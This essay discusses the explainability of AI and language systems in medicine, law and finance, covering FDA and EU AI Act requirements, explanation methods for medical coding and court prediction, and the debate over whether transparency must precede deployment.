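An exemption in American law encourages developers to explain the recommendations of clinical software. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it. One condition, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the developer must intend the professional to be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software when diagnosing or treating a patient.

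The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, dated 29 January, replaced one published on 6 January. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the agency recommends that developers meet the condition on independent review by stating the software's intended use, the patients it is suitable for and the inputs it needs, and by describing in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review reports that the FDA also recommends that the software show relevant information about the individual patient, including what is not known.

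Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia. It could cite the treatment guideline, display the kidney function used to calculate the dose, and warn that the record has no allergy information. The doctor can check all of this without knowing how the program works inside. If the kidney result is a year old, she can order a new test. Checkable content of this kind helped people reject wrong answers in the experiments by Si, Kim and their colleagues.

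However, the condition concerns what the developer intends, so a program could meet it even if most doctors never looked at the guideline. The 2026 guidance is also more permissive than the 2022 version in one respect. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* reports that the FDA now more explicitly permits software that offers a single recommendation instead of a choice.

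A developer that can't explain the basis for its program's recommendations may still be able to sell the program. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software is regulated as a medical device if it doesn't meet the conditions. The manufacturer then has to satisfy the FDA's rules for devices, which for many products include a review of safety and effectiveness before sale. An opaque program that analyses X-rays can reach hospitals this way if the manufacturer has good evidence that it works.

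### How much of a model must anyone explain?

None of these rules requires a full account of a model's internal workings. The AI Act comes closest, with the technical documentation that providers of high-risk systems must prepare for regulators. This has to cover the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The last phrase doesn't require an explanation of every number in a network. It appears in a list of things that developers decide, such as what the system should optimise, and they don't decide what an individual parameter of a language model is for. If providers had to explain more than their own decisions, none of those with a large neural network could comply.

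A recital to the Act also goes further than Article 13. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*, providers should design high-risk systems so that deployers can "understand how the AI system works". Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties. Even this phrase is compatible with the functional understanding that Liao and Wortman Vaughan describe, since the recital goes on to mention the system's strengths and limitations.

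Regulators can demand more than the public can. The July amendments allow the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, to order companies under its supervision to provide access to their systems and related explanations. Those companies include most that offer a chatbot built on their own general-purpose model. The office can enter their premises, question their staff and impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day they fail to comply. It can therefore obtain information that a company keeps secret, but not an explanation that the company's own engineers lack because the system is too complex.

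The American commentary on credit refusals and the ruling on the GDPR both require explanations to be faithful, without using the word. A lender must disclose the actual reasons for a refusal, and an organisation in the EU must describe the procedure it actually applied. Neither sets a test of accuracy. Even with an opaque model, a lender can easily check a statement such as "with 40 per cent of your limits in use, you would have passed" by running the model again with that figure. It can't check in the same way whether credit limits mattered more than payment record, because the answer depends on the baseline and the method. To rule on such a claim, a court would first have to decide which comparison the law requires.

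## How have language systems for medicine, law and finance been made explainable?

Legislators have mostly left developers to decide what an explanation of a language system should look like. Researchers have worked this out in most detail for medical coding, a routine hospital task. After a patient's stay, a trained coder reads the notes and assigns codes for diagnoses and procedures from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). These codes help determine how much the hospital is paid. A program can suggest codes, but the coder still has to find the words in the notes that justify each one. An explanation that points to the right passage would save the coder that search.

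### A passage for each diagnosis code

In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) built a network that predicts medical codes and explains its predictions. They trained it on discharge summaries, which describe a whole hospital stay, from a public collection of intensive care records called MIMIC-III. The average summary had 1,485 tokens and 16 codes, out of almost 9,000 possible codes. The words that justify a code for pneumonia don't justify one for diabetes, so a single heat map would be of little use. The network instead computes separate attention weights for every code.

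It first turns each position n in the text into a list of numbers, h_n, which also reflects the neighbouring words. Each code ℓ has its own list, u_ℓ, which the network learns in training. The network then calculates

α_ℓ,n = softmax(h_n · u_ℓ)

v_ℓ = Σ_n α_ℓ,n h_n

and a last step, much like the film program, turns v_ℓ into the probability that the code applies. To explain a code, the system shows the four consecutive words with the most attention and five words on either side.

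Mullenbach and colleagues asked a physician to judge such passages for 100 predicted codes. He saw the code, its description and passages from four methods, without knowing which method had produced which passage.

| How the method chose the passage | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Attention for each code | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Weights of a logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
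| Network without attention | 36 | 13 |

The second method did about as well as attention, although it doesn't use the network and only looks for words similar to the code's description. (It had a slight advantage because the researchers left out the 12 per cent of cases in which it found no similar words.) The physician's ratings therefore show whether a passage supports the code, which is what a coder needs to know, but not whether the network used it. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) raises the same doubt about a version of this network, citing the dispute over attention weights.

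### Checking the highlights against coders' evidence

One physician's opinion of 100 passages isn't enough to determine which method is best, and repeating the test for each new system would be expensive. *MDACE* (2023), a dataset by Cheng and colleagues, made it possible to compare methods automatically. Professional coders read the records of 302 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III and marked the words that justified each code.

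Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, used these data to compare methods. They report that most earlier studies of medical coding had relied on attention without trying alternatives, and that none had tested whether the explanations were faithful. They noticed that attention and gradients both made mistakes, but rarely the same ones. Their own method, AttInGrad, multiplies the two:

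score_n = α_n × ‖x_n ⊙ ∂f/∂x_n‖

Here x_n is the embedding of token n, f is the model's output for the code, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and ‖ ‖ is the length of the result. Suppose the token "endocarditis", an infection of the heart, has an attention weight of 0.30 and a gradient score of 0.50, while a comma has 0.40 and 0.05. Attention alone would rank the comma first, but AttInGrad ranks "endocarditis" first, with a score of 0.15 compared with 0.02 for the comma.

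Attention often ranked commas, other punctuation and stray symbols among the most important tokens. Such tokens made up 32.2 per cent of the test summaries but only 5.8 per cent of the coders' evidence. Edin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information from other words at these positions, much as Serrano and Smith had suggested for older networks. Setting the scores of all such tokens to zero raised attention's agreement with the coders from 36.5 to 40.2 per cent. This was still below AttInGrad's agreement, so AttInGrad must do more than filter out punctuation.

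They also trained some models to depend on fewer words. One had to reproduce its original output with about 90 per cent of the text hidden. The table compares the results with those of a model trained on the evidence the coders had marked. F1 combines the share of highlighted tokens that the coders had marked with the share of marked tokens that the method highlighted.

| Training | Explanation | F1 (%) | Codes without any highlight (%) |
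|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Attention | 36.6 | 21.1 |
| Ordinary | Gradients | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| Ordinary | AttInGrad | 41.5 | 3.0 |
| With much of the text hidden | AttInGrad | 41.9 | 2.8 |
| On coders' evidence | Attention | 42.2 | 13.5 |

AttInGrad did almost as well as the model trained on marked evidence, which is expensive because each new version of the codes needs its own. It also did better than attention on both ERASER measures of faithfulness. But as Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, the method still needs some marked evidence to set the score above which the system highlights a word. All the results come from one hospital's records and one type of network.

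Explanations with an F1 score of 42 per cent may still help a coder who only needs to know where to look. Beckh and colleagues found that the best model highlighted at least one correct token in about 80 per cent of cases, though it seldom highlighted exactly what the coders had marked. Some of the apparent errors were harmless. For example, if a summary mentions hypertension four times and the coder marked only the first mention, a highlight on the third counts as wrong. Two of the researchers read the explanations that had no overlap with the coders' evidence and judged that about half had the same meaning as that evidence.

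Other errors were more serious. For shingles, a model highlighted "acyclovir" as well as the name of the disease. Acyclovir is a drug for shingles, so the two often occur together, but doctors also prescribe it for other infections. If a doctor prescribed it after making the diagnosis, it can't be a reason for the diagnosis. The highlight may still be faithful, and a developer would want to know that the model relies on the drug, but a coder who needs evidence that an insurer will accept has to look elsewhere in the notes.

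The coders' evidence isn't a perfect standard either. One team marked only enough text to justify each code, while another marked everything relevant, so the second team's evidence should normally include the first's. It did so for only 55 of the 331 codes that both teams assigned to the same notes.

The tests also leave out the explanations that matter most for safety, which are those for wrong codes. Human coders marked evidence only for the codes they assigned, so when a model suggests a wrong code, there is no marked evidence to compare with its highlight. Beckh and colleagues therefore could not evaluate these explanations, and they ask researchers to at least report how many there are. A coder checking suggestions most needs help with the wrong ones, because a convincing highlight for a disease the patient doesn't have could lead her to accept the code.

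### Systems that quote the record

Newer systems generate their evidence as text. In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model to copy a passage from the notes and then write the code that the passage supports. They trained it first on about 200,000 short passages, each paired with a code, and then on only 248 complete documents with marked evidence. To cover rare diseases, they generated some of the short passages with another language model and rejected those that sounded unnatural or didn't support their codes.

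Because the model writes the quotations itself, it could make them up, so a coder should check that each one occurs in the record. Zhang and colleagues report that the model's evidence closely matched what people had marked, but its codes were often wrong. On the MDACE records, only 57.3 per cent of the codes it assigned were correct, and it found 57.1 per cent of those it should have assigned. It still did better overall than the GPT-5-based systems they compared it with.

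Even a genuine quotation is weak evidence that a code is right. A model could quote "father had diabetes" correctly and then assign the patient a code for diabetes. The coder would notice this error at once from the quotation, but she would find it harder to notice a code that the model had left out, since there would be no quotation for it. Writing the quotation before the code also doesn't prove that the model based the code on it, just as a chain of thought may not describe how a model reached its answer.

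Other researchers have applied the same idea to free text. For a shared task in 2025, teams built systems that answer patients' questions from their hospital notes and link the answers to evidence. *Loyola at ArchEHR-QA 2025* describes an entry that groups similar sentences from the notes and uses attention to find those that support the answer. This combination produced more factual answers than a baseline. Answers are harder to check here than in coding because one sentence may combine a diagnosis, a date and a dose from different notes, and a link may support only part of it.

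### Input from coders

In *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans Annotate Medical Codes?*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested a medical coding system's highlighted passages on six certified coders, who would use such a system, and two people without coding experience. The participants rated each passage as irrelevant, informative or highly informative. The researchers concluded that the highlights could benefit the professionals but not the lay annotators, who lacked the knowledge to judge them. They reported that their system predicted codes more accurately than human coders, but thought professionals still needed to review its output. The ratings don't show whether the highlights improved anyone's coding.

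*MKE-Coder* (2025) describes a system that assigns codes to Chinese hospital records. Experienced coders identified where in a record the evidence for each category of code is likely to appear. The system splits the meaning of each candidate code into parts, such as the cause, the symptoms and the part of the body, and searches the record for a sentence that supports each part. In one example, the doctor had written only that a patient had an abscess of a particular gland. The system found one sentence that confirmed the site and another with a laboratory result showing that gonorrhoea was the cause, which pointed to a more specific code. Its accuracy was 74.32 per cent, and about nine points lower when it used only the discharge summary instead of the retrieved evidence. The evidence therefore helped the system choose codes, but this doesn't show whether it would help a coder check them.

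### Predicting what a court will decide

In law, Chalkidis and colleagues (2021) built a system for cases from the European Court of Human Rights. It reads the numbered paragraphs stating the facts of a case and predicts which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicant says the state has violated. It also selects a few whole paragraphs as its rationale, because a lawyer can do little with isolated words. The researchers compared its selection with the paragraphs the Court had relied on and, for a small sample, with those chosen by a legal expert.

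A system that selects paragraphs of a legal case as its rationale can be trained with penalties like those of Lei and colleagues, which favour short rationales made of adjacent words. Chalkidis and colleagues found that some of these penalties didn't help for selecting paragraphs. The facts that matter in a case may be in paragraphs 8, 23 and 41, so there is no reason to prefer adjacent ones. They improved the rationales by also requiring that the selected paragraphs serve better as a rationale than others would, but still concluded that the task was very challenging.

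Malik and colleagues (2021) collected about 35,000 cases from the Supreme Court of India and removed the final decisions. Their best model predicted 78 per cent of the outcomes correctly, while legal experts reading the same kind of text got 94 per cent. The experts also marked the sentences that explained the outcome, and these differed considerably from the sentences that had most influenced the model.

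Suppose an expert selects paragraphs 12, 13 and 20 and a model selects 12, 31 and 40. Researchers measure such agreement as the share of all selected paragraphs that both chose, which here is one of five, or 0.2. A low score may be harmless, for instance if paragraph 31 repeats paragraph 13, but it can also mean that the model reached the right outcome for a legally invalid reason.

Suppose a prisoner complains that he spent ten months in an overcrowded cell, and a model correctly predicts that the court will find a violation. If the model relied on the name of the country, because most earlier complaints from there succeeded, rather than on the size of the cell and the length of his stay, it would make the same prediction for a prisoner with a spacious cell. His lawyer couldn't use the prediction to decide which facts to stress, and a judge couldn't cite it, because a court has to justify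 its decision by the facts and the law. A judgment that rests on the wrong reasons can be overturned on appeal, even if other reasons might have supported the same outcome. In medical coding, by contrast, if a model guesses the right code from a drug, the patient still has the disease, and the coder can look for better evidence.

In their survey *Explainable NLLP*, Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues (2025) suggest distinguishing a legal explanation from a model explanation. For the overcrowded cell, the legal explanation is that the conditions were degrading, while a faithful explanation of the model would name the country. A system that highlighted the paragraph about the cell when the model had used the country would give the kind of plausible but unfaithful explanation that Jacovi and Goldberg warn about. This is a real risk because, according to the survey, systems with built-in explanations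 mostly rely on attention. The survey also cites a study by Valvoda and Cotterell in which models and judges relied on different precedents.

These predictions are based on judgments, which courts write after hearing the case. Even the statement of the facts may already be worded in a way that supports the outcome. A lawyer who wants a prediction before the hearing has only the parties' documents, and an explanation that works on finished judgments may not work on those.

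### Reading company reports

In finance, a bank might use a program to scan thousands of company reports, label sentences as good or bad news for investors, and send the worst reports to an analyst. Suppose a report contains this sentence: "We reduced our provision for bad debts because fewer customers defaulted." This is good news, but a program trained on film reviews might well label it negative because "bad", "debts" and "defaulted" sound unfavourable. If the program highlights "defaulted" as the reason for its label, the analyst can see that it missed "fewer". Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in Practice*, a survey of explainable language systems in seven fields, say that explanations in finance must deal with specialised terms and with the high stakes of compliance and fraud detection.

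Even a simple model with readable weights can mislead the analyst. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that if several words tend to occur together and jointly predict an outcome, the model divides the weight among them. Suppose "impairment", "write-down" and "restructuring" nearly always appear together in bad reports and have a combined weight of −3, so that each may get a weight of −1. If "weather" usually appears without them and has a weight of −1.5, it will look like the most important word in a report that contains all four, although the other three together count for twice as much.

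A correct explanation is also harder to define. Researchers could ask analysts to mark the words that make a sentence good or bad news, much as coders marked evidence for diagnoses. Or they could use the share price as the correct answer, but prices also depend on what investors expected. A company's shares may fall after it reports higher profits because investors had hoped for more. A program might correctly predict that fall from the words "higher profits", but its explanation would make no sense to anyone who read only the report.

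Mohammadi and colleagues propose evaluating explanations in two stages. Researchers would first apply the same technical measures, such as tests of faithfulness, in every field, and then interpret the results by each field's standards. For the company reports, the second stage could test whether analysts who see the highlights catch more wrong labels. The survey identifies real-world use and people's judgement of explanations as neglected areas of research on explainable language systems. In financial text analysis, a good score on a technical measure therefore does not show whether analysts make better decisions, which is the main question.

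### Readers and standards

| | Medical coding | Court decisions | Company reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the explanation | Professional coders and auditors | Lawyers, judges and the parties | Analysts and compliance staff |
| What counts as a good reason | Words in the notes that justify the code | Facts and rules that are relevant in law | Words whose financial meaning supports the label |
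| How researchers can check it | Evidence marked by coders | Passages chosen by experts or relied on by the court | Evidence marked by analysts, with prices as a poor substitute |

Medicine has the clearest standard for explanations because coding rules limit what can justify a code, and a short passage is often enough. Beckh and colleagues found that marked evidence averaged about two tokens in length. Legal reasons are longer and depend on each other. For example, a paragraph about the size of a prison cell may support finding a violation only when combined with another about the length of the stay and a rule of law that may not appear in the facts. Highlighting passages in the facts can therefore show at most part of the argument.

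Tests with professionals doing their normal work are rare even in medicine. The evaluations by Edin, Beckh and their colleagues compared highlights with stored annotations. Mullenbach's physician and Kim's coders rated passages but didn't use them to complete a task. In law, Resck and colleagues found that the 40 papers they reviewed generally didn't discuss what explanations are for or use them to reveal the limits of a system. The review also describes two studies of how people use highlighted words when working with summaries of legal documents. In one, by Norkute and colleagues, people checking summaries finished faster and trusted the system more when they had highlights. Faster checking is a benefit only if people still find the errors, and greater trust could make them miss some.

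## Must a system be transparent before it can be deployed responsibly?

No method described so far lets people follow a large language model all the way from input to output. A hospital that is considering such a model has to decide whether this alone is a reason not to use it. The argument that it is has three premises:

1. A hospital, bank or court uses a system responsibly only if people can justify, contest, supervise and correct the decisions that depend on it.
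2. People can do this only if they have information about how the system reaches its output.
3. Available methods can supply that information.

The conclusion is that developers must make a system transparent before anyone deploys it. This follows from the first two premises alone. The third adds only that developers can meet the requirement, and if it is false, the requirement still stands and rules out every opaque model. A committee of the British House of Lords came close to this position in 2018. According to *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019), the committee thought it unacceptable to deploy a system that substantially affects someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions, even if this meant delaying some uses of deep neural networks.

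The second premise is ambiguous because "information about how the system reaches its output" can mean two things. On a weak reading, documentation and test results must be available before deployment. On a strong reading, people must understand how the model works. The Glasgow clinic could satisfy the weak reading with a complete data statement and error rates for every age group, even if nobody knew how the program recognises an urgent message.

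### What each task requires

Few people would reject the first premise for regulated sectors, where the law already demands much of it. How much explanation a system needs still depends on its use. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, suggest that a program that speeds up the reconstruction of medical images may need none, while one that predicts complications may need it if doctors are to assess the reasons for a predicted risk. The four tasks in the premise also call for different information:

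| Task | Example | Information that may be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Justify | A doctor defends a prescription | The guideline and the patient's test results |
| Contest | A borrower shows that her bank misreported a debt | The data used, and the result with the right figure |
| Supervise | A hospital notices that a program misses more cases among older patients | Current error rates for each group |
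| Correct | A developer stops a program from repeating a mistake | The cause of the mistake |

Only the last task seems to require knowing how the model works, and even then a developer can sometimes retrain the model on better data and test it again. But this assumes that somebody has noticed the mistake, and the best-known case for looking inside a model concerns a mistake that nobody was looking for.

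### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was for hospitals to admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of records, they rated a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression.

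Another program in the project learned readable if-then rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the rule would have sent home some of the people who most needed treatment.

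The researchers reasoned that the neural network must have learned this pattern because the rule program had. Nobody had found it by inspecting the network. They knew several ways to repair this fault, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received more intensive care, it might have rated them as low risk. The project chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern, but anyone could change its weight for asthma.

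An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the danger. Suppose that 5 per cent of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20 per cent would die without it. A model that predicts 5 per cent matches past records, because all those patients received the care. Even a trial in which doctors didn't see the model's predictions would confirm them, since the doctors would go on admitting asthma patients. The error would appear only once somebody acted on the predictions.

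Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate model that people can still read. It calculates

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

where each f_j is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each f_ij covers a pair of features. A doctor can look at every curve and delete or redraw it. On records of 14,199 patients, this model ranked pairs correctly 85.8 per cent of the time, compared with 84.6 per cent for random forests, an opaque method, and 84.3 per cent for logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern again. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as safer, which the original project had not noticed.

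The case is good evidence that reading a model can reveal faults that tests on past records miss. But the researchers recognised the asthma rule as dangerous only because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse. Their curve for age also shows a jump in risk at 86, and without more data they couldn't tell whether this came from how doctors treat very old patients or was an accident of the model.

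### Trials instead of explanations

The ethicist Alex John London (2019) draws a different lesson from the pneumonia case. The model correctly predicted who would die under normal care. The mistake was to use it to predict who would die without that care, which could not be determined from the records. He argues that hospitals should use each system only for the specific decisions for which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

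London thinks that medicine has never required more than this. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting convincing explanations. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because their theory of cancer implied that this would prevent recurrence, until trials showed the theory was wrong. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because doctors can follow it, some patients will go undiagnosed.

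Readable models can mislead in the same way. *To explain or not to explain?*, an article on software that supports clinical decisions, warns that clinicians may mistake a plausible association for a cause. For example, a doctor who saw only that asthma lowered the predicted risk might look for a biological reason.

London is right about the source of the error, but his remedy depends on somebody knowing what the data leave out. A datasheet could have stated that the records didn't separate the effects of a disease from those of its treatment, but only if its writers had already recognised the problem. In practice, the researchers recognised it because they noticed a strange rule.

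Trials can also miss rare errors. If a system makes no serious error in n independent test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because a system with that rate would pass such a test about 5 per cent of the time. After 3,000 cases without a serious error, the rate could still be one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 serious errors in a million uses. If only 20 of the test patients were pregnant, the rate for pregnant women could be as high as 14 per cent.

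The comparison with drugs is weaker for language models. Aspirin has the same composition from year to year, but a developer may change a model every few months. A trial of one version is then only indirect evidence about the next. A hospital can also restrict a coding program to coding, but it would struggle to restrict a general chatbot to the questions a trial covered.

Cinà and colleagues reply to McCoy and colleagues' 2021 version of the drug argument. They agree that thorough evaluation should be the default, but see no need to choose between evaluation and explanation. They point out that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because operators must understand the machines well enough to control their failures. This reply is only partly convincing, since test results can show users when a machine fails even if they don't understand why. They argue more convincingly that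 clinical trials are slow, expensive and often unsuccessful, so developers should use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial begins. Reading the rules served this purpose in the pneumonia project, and may have saved lives.

### Are people any more transparent?

Zerilli and colleagues object that the demand for transparency holds AI to a standard that no human expert meets. A loan officer may favour an applicant for being well dressed and sincerely give the applicant's income as the reason. Judges try to ignore prejudicial publicity, but research suggests that it affects them much as it affects jurors. When we ask such people for reasons, we expect a few sentences about the main considerations, not a description of what happened in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanations of automated decisions, but think these explanations should be of the same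 kind. They fear that a demand to inspect a system's internal workings will lead institutions to adopt simpler systems that make worse decisions.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs the argument from two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers, and if they are, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill rejects the argument. His version is blunter than the original, in which transparency is an important aim and the main question is how demanding it should be.

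Even if the first premise is true, there are reasons to doubt the second. An applicant who meets a prejudiced loan officer can try another bank, but if 30 banks use the same model, a hidden fault in it may lead all of them to refuse her. People also have long experience of how other people go wrong, and professions have built training, supervision and appeals around that experience. People have much less experience with language models, which can fail on questions a child could answer.

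It is also easier to meet a higher standard with a machine. A bank can run a model on 1,000 applications, change only the postcodes and run it again. It can't test a loan officer this way, because the officer would remember the first round. This difference justifies demanding more tests of AI than of people, which supports the weak claim. It doesn't show that anyone must understand the model's parameters, and on that point the objection by Zerilli and colleagues succeeds.

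### Can explanations supply the information?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reject the third premise for decisions about individual patients. They instead recommend rigorous validation on data from both the developer's own hospital and other hospitals. Their reasoning, as Cinà and colleagues summarise it, is that a doctor usually can't tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible and has to rely on intuition. Explanations can still be useful for studying a model's behaviour over many cases. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

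Cinà and colleagues answer that this objection applies mainly to images. A heat map that highlights a kidney doesn't show whether the model detected the kidney or some irrelevant feature in the same place. But if an explanation names a patient's glucose level, a doctor knows what that means and can judge whether it is a good reason.

Text falls between these cases. If a note reads "patient denies chest pain" and the program highlights "chest pain", a doctor understands the words but can't tell whether the program took "denies" into account. This problem, along with the evidence that explanations are often unfaithful and can make users accept wrong answers, supports Ghassemi and colleagues' position. Explanations of single outputs from language systems are not yet reliable enough to be a condition of deployment.

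The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* treats accurate prediction, medical plausibility, faithfulness, users' understanding and benefit to patients as separate properties that each need their own evidence. It proposes measuring what an explanation contributes by comparing people who see it with people who don't, while keeping the system's predictions the same.

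### Models simple enough to follow

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shares the distrust of post-hoc explanations but opposes the use of opaque models. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly could replace it. An imperfect explanation must be wrong in some cases, and if it is wrong in a tenth of them, nobody can know whether to trust it in a given case. This argument applies only to explanations that imitate a whole model. A statement about one decision, such as "with less debt you would have passed", can be exactly true even though it could not replace the model.

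Rudin's alternative is to train models that people can read. One algorithm, CORELS, searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The algorithm adds a rule only if this reduces errors by at least one percentage point (λ = 0.01). To predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, it produced three rules, which predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from a county in Florida, these rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial program used in American courts that needs over 130 entries for each defendant. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of these entries, 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130).

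COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin thinks people could interpret it if the owner published it. Rudin also reports that the score ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Many judges may not know this, but they could learn it from one sentence of documentation. Much of the COMPAS case therefore supports disclosure rather than the claim that complex models are unacceptable.

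The claim that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones applies to structured data, such as age or number of offences, where each feature already means something. In language tasks, by contrast, a model that adds up the weights of words fails on "not superb", and the single-sentence design by Glockner and colleagues did well at checking facts but badly on film reviews.

In some cases, developers can divide the task between an opaque model and a readable one. A language model could extract facts such as "asthma: yes" and "temperature: 39.2" from a patient's notes, and a readable model could then calculate the risk. The first step would remain opaque, but a nurse could check each fact against the notes. Two older projects worked partly in this way. Rudin helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid from data that included free-text repair tickets, and the most accurate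 models were small ones with meaningful features. Caruana and colleagues built a readable model of hospital readmissions with nearly 4,000 features, including summaries of doctors' notes. Its accuracy almost exactly matched that of the best opaque model.

This works when someone can list in advance the facts a decision depends on, though it misses anything left off the list, such as a nurse's remark that a patient "doesn't look right". It doesn't work for translation, summaries or conversation, because no small set of rules could produce the text they require. Rudin's answer therefore holds for many decisions based on language, but not for most systems that generate it.

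Rudin's policy proposals would still allow some opaque models to be deployed. One would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions only where an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker one would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are. This report would be useful even where the opaque model is more accurate, because a hospital could see how much accuracy it would gain by accepting the opacity.

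### Information without power

Suppose a court adopts the three published rules. A man of 19 with no criminal record can read them in a few seconds and see why the program predicts that he will be arrested. But he can't change his age, and if no judge has the authority to set the prediction aside, understanding it doesn't help him. Ananny and Crawford (2018) criticized the ideal of transparency on these grounds, arguing that people can see how a system treats them without having the power to make anyone answer for it. Even a system that satisfies the strong claim can therefore be deployed irresponsibly.

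One response is to give the information to those who can act on it. De Laat (2018), in *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data*, concludes that full transparency for oversight bodies alone is the only feasible option at present, and that extending it to the public is normally inadvisable. An inspector with legal powers can stop a bank from using a faulty model, which a refused loan applicant can't. But an inspector who examines 10,000 decisions won't know that one applicant's debt was misreported, an error the applicant would notice at once. People therefore still need explanations of the decisions made about them and a right to appeal.

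### What has to come first

The weak claim has support from both sides of this debate. London and Ghassemi's group reject explanation as a condition of deployment because they want rigorous tests instead, but a hospital can't rely on tests whose methods and results it hasn't seen. The pneumonia records show why it also needs to know how the data were produced. This requirement is demanding, given how little most developers disclose, and it continues after the first deployment. When a developer changes the model or a hospital begins to treat different patients, the old results may no longer apply.

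The strong claim has narrower support. The pneumonia case shows that understanding a model can prevent harm, but not that every model we don't understand is too dangerous to use. Rudin's argument supports requiring a readable model only where one performs as well as an opaque one. Otherwise, the argument for understanding how a system works is strongest when the system is hard to test, because errors are rare but disastrous, the people at risk are too few to test separately, or nobody can observe what would have happened under a different decision. A parole board has the last problem, because it never learns whether the prisoners it kept in custody would have reoffended. By contrast, a hospital can check a program that suggests billing codes by having a coder compare each suggestion with the patient's notes.
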